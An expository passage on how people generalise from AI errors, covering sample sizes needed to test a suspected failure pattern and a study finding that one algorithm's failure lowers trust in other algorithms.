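Developers make similar inferences when they look through errors for a pattern to publish. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, only about half of the patterns that students described held up on new images. A developer who publishes an untested pattern therefore risks giving every reader the same wrong belief.

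To test whether an AI fails more often on a certain kind of input, a developer needs enough new cases of that kind, including ones the AI gets right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall, and a developer suspects that it is right only 70% of the time on photographs taken in snow. With ten new snow photographs, they would expect nine right answers if the suspicion is false and seven if it is true, but chance could easily produce either result whether or not the suspicion is true. With 100 photographs, they would expect 90 or 70, and chance is very unlikely to produce 70 right answers if the true rate is 90%, or 90 if it is 70%.

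### From one AI system to another

Some people who read about one AI's failure lower their opinion of other AI systems too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, mostly about AI that governments use to allocate benefits or detect fraud. In the first studies, participants read real news articles. The researchers found that people generalised one algorithm's failure to a different algorithm more than they generalised one person's failure to a different person.

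Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are. Psychologists have long found that members of a group tend to see outsiders as all the same. When 300 participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they belonged to the same group as various decision-makers, the average was 5.34 for humans and 1.86 for algorithms. They report further support from a study that emphasised how varied the members of each group were.

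Longoni and colleagues studied how people judge systems that have not failed, whereas algorithm aversion concerns the system that failed. They also studied how these judgments affected people's willingness to apply for public services, but they did not ask anyone to accept or reject a particular answer.

Whether one AI system's failure is good evidence about another depends on what the two have in common. Government agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own, so a fault in one state's benefits algorithm is poor evidence about another state's fraud detector. But two chatbots with different names may run on the same language model, so a user who has seen one invent a reference is right to check the other's references. A failure example would help readers judge this if it named the underlying model and explained whether the fault came from the model or from the product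 built on it.
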